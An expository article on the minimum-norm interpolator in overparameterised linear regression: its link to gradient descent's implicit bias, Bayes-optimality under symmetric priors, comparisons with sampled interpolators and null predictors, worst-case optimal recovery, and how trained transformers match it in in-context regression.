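# The minimum-norm interpolator as a benchmark for learners that fit their training data exactly

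## Exact fits, norms and the reference points used to judge a learner

In machine learning, an interpolator is a model that reproduces every label in its training data exactly. If a model has more adjustable weights than training examples, infinitely many interpolators usually exist, and their predictions on new inputs can differ greatly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest weights, usually measured by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. In linear models it has a simple formula, and ordinary gradient descent reaches it without an explicit penalty on large weights. Theorists can often compute its error exactly, which makes it a convenient benchmark for other learners.

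### One example and two weights

A linear model with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂). If its only training example is the input x = (1, 2) with the label y = 5, the model fits the example exactly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. This equation describes a line in the plane of possible weights, and every point on the line is an interpolator.

| Weights | Squared norm | Answer to (1, 0) | Answer to (0, 1) | Answer to (2, 4) |
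|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| (5, 0) | 25 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| (−1, 3) | 10 | −1 | 3 | 10 |

All three agree on (2, 4), which is twice the training input. They disagree on every input that is not a multiple of (1, 2), because the example gives no information about the perpendicular direction (2, −1). Choosing among the fits requires an assumption about that direction.

With n examples and d weights, stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y. The set of interpolators is then {w : Xw = y}. The ratio γ = d/n, here equal to 2, measures how overparameterised the problem is. As Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, put it, the data fix the weights only up to the null space of X, meaning the directions v for which Xv = 0. Provided that the rows of X are linearly independent, the smallest fit is

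ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of X. In the example XXᵀ = 1² + 2² = 5, so ŵ = (1, 2) × (1/5) × 5 = (1, 2).

By Pythagoras's theorem, no other exact fit has a smaller norm than ŵ. The vector ŵ is a linear combination of the rows of X. Any other fit has the form ŵ + v with Xv = 0, so v is perpendicular to every row and therefore to ŵ, which gives ‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖². For example, the fit (5, 0) is (1, 2) + (4, −2), and its squared norm is 5 + 20 = 25.

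Weights with a small norm can still have a large error. Suppose the labels are y = Xw⋆ + ξ, where w⋆ is the vector of true weights and ξ is noise. The excess risk of w is the average of (xᵀ(w − w⋆))² over new inputs x, which is how much larger the average squared error of w is than that of w⋆. When the input coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, the excess risk equals the squared distance ‖w − w⋆‖².

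The simplest learner to compare with is the null predictor, which ignores the data and always predicts zero. Suppose the true coefficients in the example are (−1, 3) and there is no noise. The null predictor then has an excess risk of 10, and the minimum-norm interpolator has an excess risk of 5. The fit (5, 0) also matches the training data exactly, but its excess risk is 45, so an exact fit can be much worse than the null predictor.

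### Which fit a training algorithm reaches

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. For the squared loss ½‖Xw − y‖², each step subtracts a multiple of Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a combination of the training inputs. Weights that start at zero therefore have the form w = Xᵀa for some vector a. If the algorithm reaches an exact fit, XXᵀa = y, so a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y and the weights equal the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ.

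In the example, with a step size of 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and so on towards (1, 2), halving the remaining distance each time. They stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2) throughout.

Nothing in the loss favours small weights, yet gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit the data. This is called its implicit bias. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that the result still holds with a different step size, with updates on random subsets of the examples, and with the usual forms of momentum from a zero start. The starting point does matter, because in general gradient descent reaches the fit nearest to where it began. A run from (4, −2), for example, ends at (5, 0), the largest of the three fits in the table.

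Other algorithms favour fits that are small by other measures. On the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ₁ norm) is (0, 2.5), while the fit whose largest entry is smallest (the ℓ∞ or max-norm) is (5/3, 5/3). Mirror descent lets the user choose the measure by picking a convex function ψ, called the potential. The algorithm takes its gradient steps on the transformed weights ∇ψ(w) instead of on w. If a run starts at the minimum of ψ, the transformed weights stay in the span of the inputs, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove that if the run reaches an exact fit, it is the one with the smallest ψ. When ψ is half the squared Euclidean norm, mirror descent is the same as gradient descent. The entropy potential, the sum of w log w − w over the weights, has its minimum at (1, 1), and from there mirror descent reaches roughly (1.35, 1.82) in the example.

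In regression, an algorithm associated with a norm does not always find the fit that minimises that norm. Steepest descent generalises gradient descent by measuring the length of a step in an arbitrary norm. Gunasekar and colleagues ran it with the ℓ₄⸝₃ norm on a regression problem with two examples and three weights. The fit it reached depended on the step size, and even in the limit of tiny steps it was not the minimum-norm fit.

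Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of the gradient, is steepest descent in the max-norm. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove that it reaches the smallest max-norm fit when there is a single training input, the weights start at zero and the steps shrink suitably. Their formula for this fit, y·sign(x)/‖x‖₁, gives (5/3, 5/3) here. The counterexample of Gunasekar and colleagues is a reason not to assume that the result holds for more than one input.

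Adam, the standard optimiser for large neural networks, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and often behaves like sign descent. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, accordingly describe both as selecting the smallest max-norm solution "in various regimes". That qualification is needed, partly because most of the evidence concerns classification, where the relevant quantity is the margin by which a classifier gets its training examples right. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, restate an earlier result that Adam favours the max-norm margin if its steps shrink fast enough. They then prove that in deep linear networks, no fixed norm describes the solution Adam reaches if its steps shrink slowly, or if they stay constant and the network has more than two layers. The solution then depends on the starting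 weights. Batch size also matters. In the experiments of *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam with one example per step ended nearer to the Euclidean solution than to the max-norm one.

The choice of norm also matters outside linear models. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) describes an experiment that trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, by mirror descent with several potentials. The ℓ₁₀ norm gave the best accuracy on new images, ahead of ordinary gradient descent, and the ℓ₁ norm did relatively badly, an ordering that no theory predicts.

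### Prior, posterior and sampled fits

Minimizing a norm is only one way to choose among exact fits. The best way is precisely defined once we specify a prior, which is the probability distribution over possible truths before the data are seen. The posterior is that distribution after the data have ruled out some possibilities and reweighted the rest.

Suppose the truth is equally likely to be (1, 2), (5, 0), (−1, 3) or (3, 3), and the labels have no noise. The training example rules out (3, 3), which would have produced the label 9, and leaves the other three with probability one third each. Without noise, updating only removes the candidates that don't fit the data and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. In the words of *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026), every weight vector that reproduces the labels "remains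 a possible explanation of the data".

A learner can predict with the posterior mean, which is the average over the posterior, or with a posterior sample, which is a single random draw from it. Here the mean is (5/3, 5/3), and a sample is one of the three surviving vectors. The mean is also the smallest max-norm fit in this example, but only by coincidence. When the labels are noise-free, a posterior sample is also a sampled interpolator, a weight vector drawn at random from the prior, conditioned on fitting the data.

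The predictor with the lowest expected error under a known prior is called Bayes-optimal. For squared error it is the posterior mean, a standard result that *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives by splitting the expected squared distance between a guess and the truth into two terms. The first is the spread of the posterior around its mean, which does not depend on the guess. The second is the squared distance from the guess to that mean, which is zero only when the guess is the mean.

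If the prior is correct, a posterior sample has exactly twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean. Conditional on the data, the truth and the sample are independent draws from the same distribution, so they have the same average squared distance from the mean, and these two averages add up to the sample's expected squared error. *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions* (2026) uses this identity for a problem about matching two sets of points. Averaging several samples removes most of the extra error. *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022) gives the error of an average of P samples as (P + 1)/P times the minimum, so the average of ten samples has an error only 10% above that of the exact mean.

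### Two meanings of "oracle"

Computer scientists and statisticians both speak of oracles, and they mean nearly opposite things.

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary subroutine that solves a search problem in one step, however hard the problem is. The oracle in *Learning with Simulators* (2026) takes a set of labelled examples and returns a function that fits them all, or reports that none exists. It has no information beyond the examples. When many functions fit, the oracle's definition must also specify which one it returns. *An Exponential Deterministic–Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026) proves that this choice can greatly affect a deterministic learner's performance. With one selection rule, a learner facing T questions needs only about log₂ T oracle calls and makes about log₂ T mistakes, but with another, similar-looking rule, the total of calls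 and mistakes grows in proportion to T.

The minimum-norm oracle is a computational oracle that takes the training data and always returns the exact fit with the smallest norm. In linear regression with the Euclidean norm, the pseudoinverse gives this fit, so no idealisation is needed. The idealisation matters for neural networks, where finding the smallest exact fit can be a hard search problem. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) studies the exact fit with the smallest weights in networks of unlimited width, as a starting point for understanding what gradient descent learns.

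In statistics, an oracle is chosen with knowledge of the truth. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) describe it as the best member of a given family of predictors, the one a statistician would pick with infinite data. *Adaptive thresholding estimation of a Poisson intensity with infinite support* (2008) notes that it "is not a true estimator", because it depends on the unknown function.

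Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, define the best possible interpolator as the exact fit with the lowest error on new data. It is an oracle in the statistician's sense, because finding it requires knowing the true weights and the noise. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the noise is 2, so that the label is again 5. With uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, the best possible interpolator is (1.4, 1.8), the point nearest to (1, 1) on the line of exact fits, and its excess risk is 0.8. The minimum-norm interpolator is still (1, 2), with an excess risk of 1. A learner that has only the data cannot distinguish this case from one in which the true weights are (1, 2) and the noise is zero.

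### What each comparison isolates

The example with three surviving truths is small enough to score every reference point by hand, again for uncorrelated inputs of unit variance.

| Reference point | What it uses | Weights it returns | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible interpolator | data, true weights, noise | the true weights | 0 |
| Bayes-optimal predictor | data, correct prior | (5/3, 5/3) | 7.8 |
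| Minimum-norm oracle | data | (1, 2) | 8.3 |
| Null predictor | nothing | (0, 0) | 13.3 |
| Sampled interpolator | data, correct prior | one of the three fits, at random | 15.6 |

The order depends on the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero and equally wide in all directions, and there is no noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is Bayes-optimal.

Comparing a learner with the null predictor tests whether it has learned anything useful from the data. When the prior is centred on zero, the null predictor's answer of zero is the prior mean, which *Certain Relations between Mutual Information and Fidelity of Statistical Estimation* (2010) calls the trivial estimator for the case without data. In the table, the sampled interpolator fails this test even though it fits the training data perfectly and uses the correct prior.

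The gap between the minimum-norm oracle and the Bayes-optimal predictor is the extra error from choosing a predictor by its norm instead of by a better-informed rule. When the labels are noisy, the gap also includes the extra error from fitting them exactly, which the Bayes-optimal predictor is not required to do and generally does not.

The excess risk of the best possible interpolator is the part of the error that no exact fit can avoid. The gap between a real learner's risk and that of the best possible interpolator is harder to interpret, because much of it comes from the learner not knowing the truth. In the table, even the optimal learner's risk is 7.8 higher than the best possible interpolator's.

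Comparing a trained model with the minimum-norm interpolator tests whether training finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. If the two differ, the algorithm may have stalled, or it may favour a different norm or none at all. The trained model is not necessarily worse, since the fit with the smallest norm may not be the best one.

Researchers isolate the effect of the training algorithm by comparing trained models with sampled ones that have the same architecture and fit the same data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) uses randomly sampled networks for this purpose. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) use the comparison to test whether networks that generalise well occupy most of the weight space that fits the data.

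The sampled model depends on the prior over weights, so a different prior could change the result of the comparison. For squared error, a single sample also carries the factor of two derived above, so a trained model can beat it just by being near the middle of the posterior. In the table, the minimum-norm fit has about half the error of the sampled model, and nearly all of that advantage comes from not drawing at random.

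## Noise-free linear regression, where the smallest solution is Bayes-optimal

When the labels contain no noise, y = Xw⋆, so the true weights w⋆ fit the training data exactly. Like every exact fit, they have the form w⋆ = ŵ + v⋆, where ŵ is the minimum-norm interpolator and Xv⋆ = 0. The labels determine ŵ but don't directly constrain v⋆, which can lie anywhere in a space of d − n dimensions if the n training inputs are linearly independent. A learner must therefore rely on the prior to guess v⋆, and for a large family of priors the best guess is zero.

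### Why the posterior mean is the smallest fit

Suppose the prior has a finite mean and is rotationally symmetric about zero, so that it favours no direction over any other. Two examples are the Gaussian N(0, τ²I), under which the weights are independent and each has variance τ², and the uniform distribution on a sphere centred at zero.

Any possible true weight vector can be written as ŵ + v, where v is the part that the data do not determine. Reversing v gives ŵ − v, which produces the same labels because Xv = 0 and has the same length because v is perpendicular to ŵ. This reversal is a reflection, which leaves a symmetric prior unchanged, so the two vectors were equally likely before the data were observed and remain equally likely afterwards. The whole posterior splits into such pairs, each with midpoint ŵ, so the posterior mean is ŵ.

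Suppose the prior in the two-weight example, with training input (1, 2) and label 5, is uniform on the circle of radius 5. Only two points on the circle fit the data, (5, 0) and (−3, 4), and each has posterior probability one half. Their mean is (1, 2), the minimum-norm interpolator. Its length is only about 2.2, so it cannot be the true weight vector under this prior, but it still gives the best predictions.

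*Average Case Optimal Algorithms in Hilbert Spaces* (Wasilkowski and Wozniakowski, 1982) proves the result with the same reflection but without computing a posterior. For any guess g at the weights, the average squared distance to the two possible weight vectors ŵ + v and ŵ − v is ‖g − ŵ‖² + ‖v‖². The choice g = ŵ minimises this for every such pair, so no other rule has a lower average error.

The distribution of the test inputs does not matter either. For a single input x, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean of xᵀw⋆, which is xᵀŵ. Since ŵ is optimal at every input, it is also optimal on average over any distribution of inputs, whatever the covariance.

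ŵ is optimal on average over the prior, but for particular true weights it can do worse than the null predictor. If the true weights are (−1, 3) and every test input is (1, 0), the correct output is −1 and ŵ predicts 1. Its squared error is 4, while the null predictor's is 1. This cannot happen when the coordinates of the test input are uncorrelated and have unit variance, because the excess risk of ŵ is then ‖v⋆‖², which is never larger than the null predictor's ‖w⋆‖².

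The proof also works under a weaker condition than full rotational symmetry. Wasilkowski and Wozniakowski require only that the one reflection determined by the training inputs leaves the prior unchanged. They also show that the best linear rule depends only on the prior's mean and covariance, for any prior with finite variance. So if the mean is zero and the covariance is a multiple of the identity, ŵ is the best linear rule even without symmetry, though a nonlinear rule may do better. Consistent with this, Varma and Hassibi compare fits that minimise many convex functions and find that the best function depends on the whole distribution of the true weights.

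### Priors with unequal widths

A prior may be wider in some directions than in others. Let Φ be its covariance matrix, and suppose that w⋆ = Φ^½u, where u has a rotationally symmetric distribution. The data then say that XΦ^½u = y, which is an ordinary regression problem for u. By the argument above, the posterior mean of u is the smallest u that fits. Multiplying it by Φ^½ gives the posterior mean of the weights:

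ŵ_Φ = ΦXᵀ(XΦXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The Bayes-optimal solution has the smallest √(wᵀΦ⁻¹w) of all exact fits. A weight counts more in this norm if it is likely to be small under the prior. If Φ is a multiple of the identity, the solution is the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator.

Suppose the first weight in the two-weight example has prior variance 4 and the second has prior variance 1. Then ΦXᵀ = (4, 2) and XΦXᵀ = 8, so the Bayes-optimal weights are (4, 2) × 5/8 = (2.5, 1.25). The squared norm w₁²/4 + w₂² is 3.125 for these weights and 4.25 for the Euclidean solution (1, 2). The Bayes-optimal solution attributes more of the label to the first weight, which was more likely to be large.

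If the prior is centred on a vector m instead of zero, the posterior mean is the exact fit nearest to m in the same norm. When the prior is equally wide in all directions, gradient descent started at m reaches this fit, so the starting point acts as the prior mean. The covariance formula also applies to function spaces, where it gives the prediction of a noise-free Gaussian process.

### The cost of drawing one fit at random

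Suppose the prior is N(0, τ²I) and the test inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, so that excess risk is squared distance from the truth. Given the data, v⋆ has variance τ² in each of d − n independent directions. The minimum-norm oracle sets v⋆ to zero, so its expected excess risk is τ²(d − n). More generally, Alexanderian (2023), in *On Bayes risk of the posterior mean in linear inverse problems*, shows that with Gaussian priors and noise, the expected squared error of the posterior mean is the trace of the posterior covariance, which is the sum of the remaining variances. As the noise goes to zero, n of these variances vanish and the other d − n stay at τ².

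One posterior sample has the form ŵ + v′, where v′ is drawn independently from the same distribution as v⋆. Its expected error is 2τ²(d − n), twice that of the posterior mean. This factor of two holds for any correct prior. The average of k samples has an expected error of (1 + 1/k)τ²(d − n), and the null predictor's is τ²d.

With d = 100 weights, the errors in units of τ² are as follows.

| Predictor | n = 25 | n = 50 | n = 75 |
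|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm oracle | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Average of ten sampled interpolators | 82.5 | 55 | 27.5 |
| Average of three sampled interpolators | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| One sampled interpolator | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Null predictor | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With 25 examples, a single sampled interpolator again does worse than the null predictor, which always answers zero. A single draw beats the null predictor only when n is more than half of d, that is, when the overparameterisation ratio γ is below 2. At n = 25, averaging three draws only matches the null predictor.

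The sampled interpolator's squared length averages 100τ², the same as that of the true weights, while the squared length of ŵ averages only 25τ². But the sampled interpolator's direction in the 75 unseen dimensions is a pure guess, which on average predicts worse than setting those components to zero, as ŵ does. An implausibly small weight norm therefore doesn't by itself make a learner a poor predictor.

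A sampler that draws from the exact posterior has, on average, twice the Bayes-optimal squared error, so comparing its raw error with the optimum would make it look bad. *Sampling from the Random Linear Model via Stochastic Localization* (2024) therefore halves the measured squared error of its sampling algorithm before plotting it against the optimum, so that an exact sampler would match the optimal curve.

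For this prior, the remaining uncertainty depends on the training inputs but not on the labels. A learner that can choose its inputs therefore gains nothing by waiting for each label before choosing the next input. In *Can adaption help on the average?*, Wasilkowski and Woźniakowski prove more generally that, for a class of symmetric priors that includes the Gaussian ones, some fixed plan of measurements is as good as any adaptive plan.

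### Sampling from a prior of the wrong width

An experimenter who samples interpolators has to choose the width of the prior, and rarely knows the right one. Let the sampler use N(0, s²I) while the true weights come from N(0, τ²I). The unseen part v′ of a sampled fit now has variance s² in each direction. It is independent of v⋆ and both have mean zero, so their variances add and the expected excess risk is

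(τ² + s²)(d − n).

The τ² term is the oracle's error, and the s² term is the extra error from the random draw. This split holds even if the true weights aren't Gaussian. For any fixed true weights and any test input x, the squared error of a sampled fit averages (xᵀv⋆)² plus the variance of xᵀv′, since v′ has mean zero.

For d = 100 and n = 25, a sampler with s = 2τ has an error of 375τ², one with the correct width (s = τ) has an error of 150τ², and one with s = τ/2 has an error of 93.75τ². The error of a single draw keeps falling as the prior gets narrower than the correct width, and in the limit s → 0 the sampled interpolator becomes the minimum-norm interpolator. The posterior mean is ŵ at every width, so the width affects the error of an average of k draws only through the term s²/k.

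The ratio between the sampler's error and the oracle's is 1 + s²/τ², which can take any value above one. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the oracle's solution in this problem, so it beats a sampled interpolator by that factor, which the experimenter sets by choosing s. We can conclude little from a trained model beating sampled ones unless the experimenter also reports the width of the prior and how the results change with it.

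The same formula appears in *Exact theory of next-token prediction* (An and Huang, 2026), which studies a linear self-attention layer, a simplified component of a transformer, with D adjustable weights. The true weights are independent standard Gaussians, and the training data are αD sequences of N tokens. Each sequence supplies N equations, so when αN is below 1, a fraction 1 − αN of the weight space remains undetermined. Without noise, the error of the posterior mean is exactly 1 − αN, and one posterior sample has twice that error. If the sampler's prior has variance 1/λ instead of 1, the sample's error is (1 + 1/λ)(1 − αN), which is the prior-scale formula with τ² = 1 and s² = 1/λ, divided by the number of weights. The paper's simulations with 500 weights agree with the theory.

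Narrow priors also occur in PAC-Bayes theory, which gives guarantees about the average error of models drawn from a posterior. *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion* (Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues, 2023) uses a posterior with two temperatures. Lowering the likelihood temperature forces a closer fit to the data, and lowering the prior temperature concentrates the prior on weights with a small value of a function R. When R(w) = ½‖w‖², the prior is Gaussian and its temperature is s².

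The limit depends on the order in which the temperatures go to zero. If the likelihood temperature goes first, only exact fits remain, and lowering the prior temperature then selects the one with the smallest R, which in linear regression is ŵ. If the prior temperature goes first, the posterior concentrates on the minimiser of R regardless of the data, which here means zero weights and the null predictor. If both fall at the same rate, the limit trades off fit against size. For squared loss and this R, it is ridge regression, which does not fit the labels exactly.

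Hodgkinson and colleagues prove their guarantee at the prior temperature that makes their bound tightest, not in the cold limit of the prior. For a linear model with one output, this temperature is ‖ŵ‖²/n. Under the Gaussian prior, ‖ŵ‖² averages τ²n, so the chosen temperature averages τ², the variance of the correct prior. A narrower prior would give draws with a lower error but a looser bound, because it would put less probability near the weights that fit, and PAC-Bayes bounds become looser as the posterior moves away from the prior.

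### Averages of exact fits

Every predictor in the table except the null predictor, including the averages, has zero training error. If several functions, linear or not, all give the label yᵢ at the input xᵢ, their average does too. With noise-free labels, the posterior contains only functions that fit the data. The Bayes-optimal predictor for squared error is the average of those functions, so it interpolates under any prior that allows for the true function.

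The posterior mean need not belong to the class of functions that the prior describes. Suppose the true function on the interval from 0 to 1 is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at an unknown point, with every position equally likely. The training data are the label 0 at x = 0 and the label 1 at x = 1, which every such step fits. The posterior mean at x is the probability that the jump is at or before x, which is x. The Bayes-optimal predictor is therefore a straight line, which passes through both training points but is not a step function. Its squared error, averaged over x and the position of the jump, is 1/6, while a randomly drawn step has an error of 1/3.

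Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, use a prior for linear regression with ten weights in which the first weight is either 3 or −3 with equal probability and the others are standard Gaussians. In a version with two weights, if the training input is (1, 2) and the label is 1, the only weight vectors that fit are (3, −1) and (−3, 2). The Gaussian prior on the second weight makes the first vector about 4.5 times as likely as the second, so the posterior mean is roughly (1.91, −0.45). This mean fits the example, since 1.91 − 0.90 is 1 up to rounding, but no model in the class has a first weight of 1.91. It is also far from the minimum-norm interpolator, which is (0.2, 0.4). The Bayes-optimal predictor therefore fits noise-free data exactly in general, but whether it has the smallest norm depends on the symmetry of the prior.

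In a nonlinear model, the average has to be over predictions, not weights. For example, the model f(x) = w₁w₂x fits the training input 1 with label 1 when its weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The average of these two functions also fits, but the average of the two weight vectors is (0, 0), which predicts zero everywhere.

### A guarantee without a prior

A learner may know only an upper limit on the size of the true weights, with no prior to average over. Mathematicians studied this problem, called optimal recovery, long before machine learning researchers did. In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) build on early results by Golomb and Weinberger (1959) and Micchelli and Rivlin (1977). They do so because nobody can verify, even in principle, the usual assumption that training and test data are independent draws from one distribution.

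Suppose the learner knows that ‖w⋆‖ ≤ r. The possible values of w⋆ are then the vectors ŵ + v with Xv = 0 and ‖v‖² ≤ r² − ‖ŵ‖². They form a ball centred at ŵ within the set of exact fits. Guessing ŵ therefore gives a squared error of at most r² − ‖ŵ‖². Any other guess has a larger squared error for some w⋆ on the edge of the ball, by the same pairing of ŵ + v with ŵ − v that gave the posterior mean. So ŵ has the smallest worst-case error. The error bound depends on r, but ŵ does not, so the learner can make the best guess without knowing r.

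In the two-weight example with r = 5, the possible true weight vectors form the segment from (−3, 4) to (5, 0). For the input (1, 0), the correct answer could be anything from −3 to 5. The minimum-norm interpolator predicts 1, the midpoint of that range, so its error is at most 4.

Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, describe the general principle as placing the answer in the "middle" of the set of functions that remain possible. This point, called the Chebyshev centre, minimises the worst-case error for the particular labels observed, which is a stronger property than minimising the worst case over all possible labels. *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) notes that the definition gives no practical way to find the centre, but the Euclidean case is unusually easy. According to *S-Procedure Relaxation* (2023), when the possible truths form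 an ellipsoid centred on zero in a Hilbert space, the classical spline algorithm, which is minimum-norm interpolation, is optimal in both senses.

Raginsky and Recht use this geometry to bound the average squared error over any given test set by the product of two quantities. The first is the square of a measure of how much a function of norm one can vary on the test inputs if it is zero on all the training inputs. The second is the increase in the squared minimum norm when the model has to fit the test data as well. For a single test point, the error equals the bound. If the true weights in the example are (−1, 3) and the test input is (1, 0), the first quantity is 4/5. Fitting both points requires the weights (−1, 3), which raises the squared norm from 5 to 10, so the second quantity is 5. The product is 4, the squared error found earlier for this case.

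The worst-case guarantee can be much weaker than the average-case result. With 100 weights and 25 examples, as before, typical values are ‖w⋆‖² = 100τ² and ‖ŵ‖² = 25τ², and the unseen part of a typical test input has squared length 75. Under the Gaussian prior, the expected squared error on that input is 75τ². The worst case is 75 × 75τ² = 5,625τ², because v⋆ could point entirely along the unseen part of that input. The limit on the norm allows this alignment, although a symmetric prior makes it very unlikely.

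Any other exact fit that respects the norm limit has at most twice the worst-case distance of ŵ, and so at most four times its worst-case squared error, because any two points of a ball are at most two radii apart. In the example, the fit (5, 0) reaches this bound, with a worst-case squared error of 80 against 20 for ŵ. The factor-of-two bound on distance holds for any norm.

The smallest fit is not exactly optimal for every norm. Krieg and Ullrich's introductory example uses functions with a slope of at most one. Suppose such a function on the interval from 0 to 1 equals 0 at x = 0 and ½ at x = 1. The fit with the smallest maximum slope is the straight line, which equals 0.125 at x = ¼. The slope limit allows any value there from −0.25 to 0.25, a range whose midpoint is 0. The straight line can therefore be wrong by 0.375 at that point, while the midpoint of the possible values is never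 wrong by more than 0.25 anywhere on the interval.

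## Transformers that learn regression from examples in the prompt

We can also use the Gaussian problem from the previous section to test trained neural networks. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, receives a prompt containing n pairs (x, y) from a new linear function, followed by a new input, and predicts that input's label. Its parameters stay fixed, so it can learn about this function only from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. The network has no regression formula built in, but we can compare its prediction with that of the minimum-norm interpolator fitted to the same n pairs.

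### The training task and its target curve

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) designed the experiment that most later work copies. For each training prompt they drew a true weight vector w⋆ from N(0, I) in d = 20 dimensions, drew the inputs from the same distribution, and computed noise-free labels y = xᵀw⋆. They trained a network with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters to predict each label from the pairs before it, minimizing the average squared error. Over 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, training covered 32 million different linear functions.

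The best possible error curve follows from the previous section. Under this prior the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ is Bayes-optimal, with an expected squared error of d − n, while the null predictor's is d. Dividing by d gives a normalised error of

1 − n/d for n ≤ d, and 0 after that.

When d = 20, the error falls linearly from 1 with no examples to 0 with twenty. A sampled interpolator has twice this error.

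A learner that matches this curve must make the same predictions as ŵ. Because ŵ is the posterior mean, any other predictor's expected squared error equals that of ŵ plus the average squared difference between their predictions. For example, if a transformer had a normalised error of 0.52 at ten examples, the average squared difference between its predictions and the minimum-norm predictions would be 0.02 on the same scale. Two suboptimal learners can have equal errors and still make different predictions.

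### How closely the first transformers followed it

The network that Garg and colleagues trained had an error comparable to that of the minimum-norm solution at every prompt length they tried. At 20 examples, where the optimum is zero, its error was 0.02, and at 40 examples it was 0.0006. The network could not have reached errors this low by recalling weight vectors from training, because even the best match among the 32 million training vectors would leave an error of about 0.2.

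Another of their tests isolates the preference for small weights. They chose a query input perpendicular to every input in the prompt, so the examples carried no information about its label. A model that fits the examples exactly can predict any value for that query, but the minimum-norm interpolator predicts zero. The transformer's predictions were also close to zero, with a normalised error near 1.

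*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared the transformer's predictions directly with those of other methods, rather than comparing errors. The main network had 16 layers and a hidden size of 512, and the regression problems had eight dimensions. For almost any number of examples, the normalised squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of the minimum-norm solution was below 0.01. Nearest-neighbour averaging and a single step of gradient descent matched the transformer much less closely.

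They then trained on noisy labels. With noise variance σ² and prior variance τ², the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²)I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

For the training input (1, 2) with label 5, and σ² = τ², ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty gives the weights (0.83, 1.67). These weights predict 4.17 instead of 5 for that example, so they no longer interpolate. Akyürek and colleagues compared the transformer's predictions with those of ridge regression under various penalties, and the Bayes-optimal penalty fit best for every combination of σ² and τ².

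A transformer trained without noise does not make this adjustment when its prompts contain noise. Garg and colleagues added noise of variance one to the prompts of their transformer, and its error still followed that of least squares, including a peak near 20 examples. The rule a transformer applies to a prompt thus depends on the problems it was trained on, even if a different rule would suit the prompt better.

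### Weights with a different structure

The minimum-norm interpolator has the same curve for every distribution of true weights, because standard Gaussian inputs span a random n-dimensional space that captures, on average, a fraction n/d of any vector's squared length. If the weights have structure that a learner can exploit, the Bayes-optimal curve lies below the interpolator's.

Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on four such families. For each family, they compared the network's errors with those of a reference solution. They also queried the network on 2d new inputs after the same prompt and solved for the weights of the linear function implied by its predictions.

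| True weights | Reference solution | Status of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, with variances proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, … along successive directions | exact fit with the smallest wᵀΣ⁻¹w, where Σ is the prior covariance | Bayes-optimal |
| 3 non-zero weights out of 20 | Lasso, which penalises the ℓ₁ norm | a strong practical method |
| 20 weights, each +1 or −1 | exact fit with the smallest max-norm | recovers the truth from somewhat more than d/2 examples |
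| a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one | exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) | a strong practical method |

For the skewed Gaussian weights, the transformer's implied weights were almost identical to the Bayes-optimal ones at every prompt length. For sparse and sign weights, its errors were close to the reference solution's. For low-rank matrices, its errors were lower than the reference solution's, although that problem needed a network with 24 layers.

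Matching a good reference algorithm is weaker evidence than matching the Bayes-optimal predictor, as the sparse case illustrates. Garg and colleagues had earlier measured normalised errors of 0.58 for their transformer and 0.62 for the Lasso after five examples, and 0.09 and 0.08 after ten. Both beat the minimum-norm interpolator, whose errors are 0.75 and 0.5. The transformer had learned to exploit sparsity about as well as a standard algorithm, but this is still far from optimal. There are only 1,140 ways to choose the three nonzero weights out of twenty, and a wrong choice almost never fits four noise-free examples, so a learner that tried them all would have zero error from the fourth example on.

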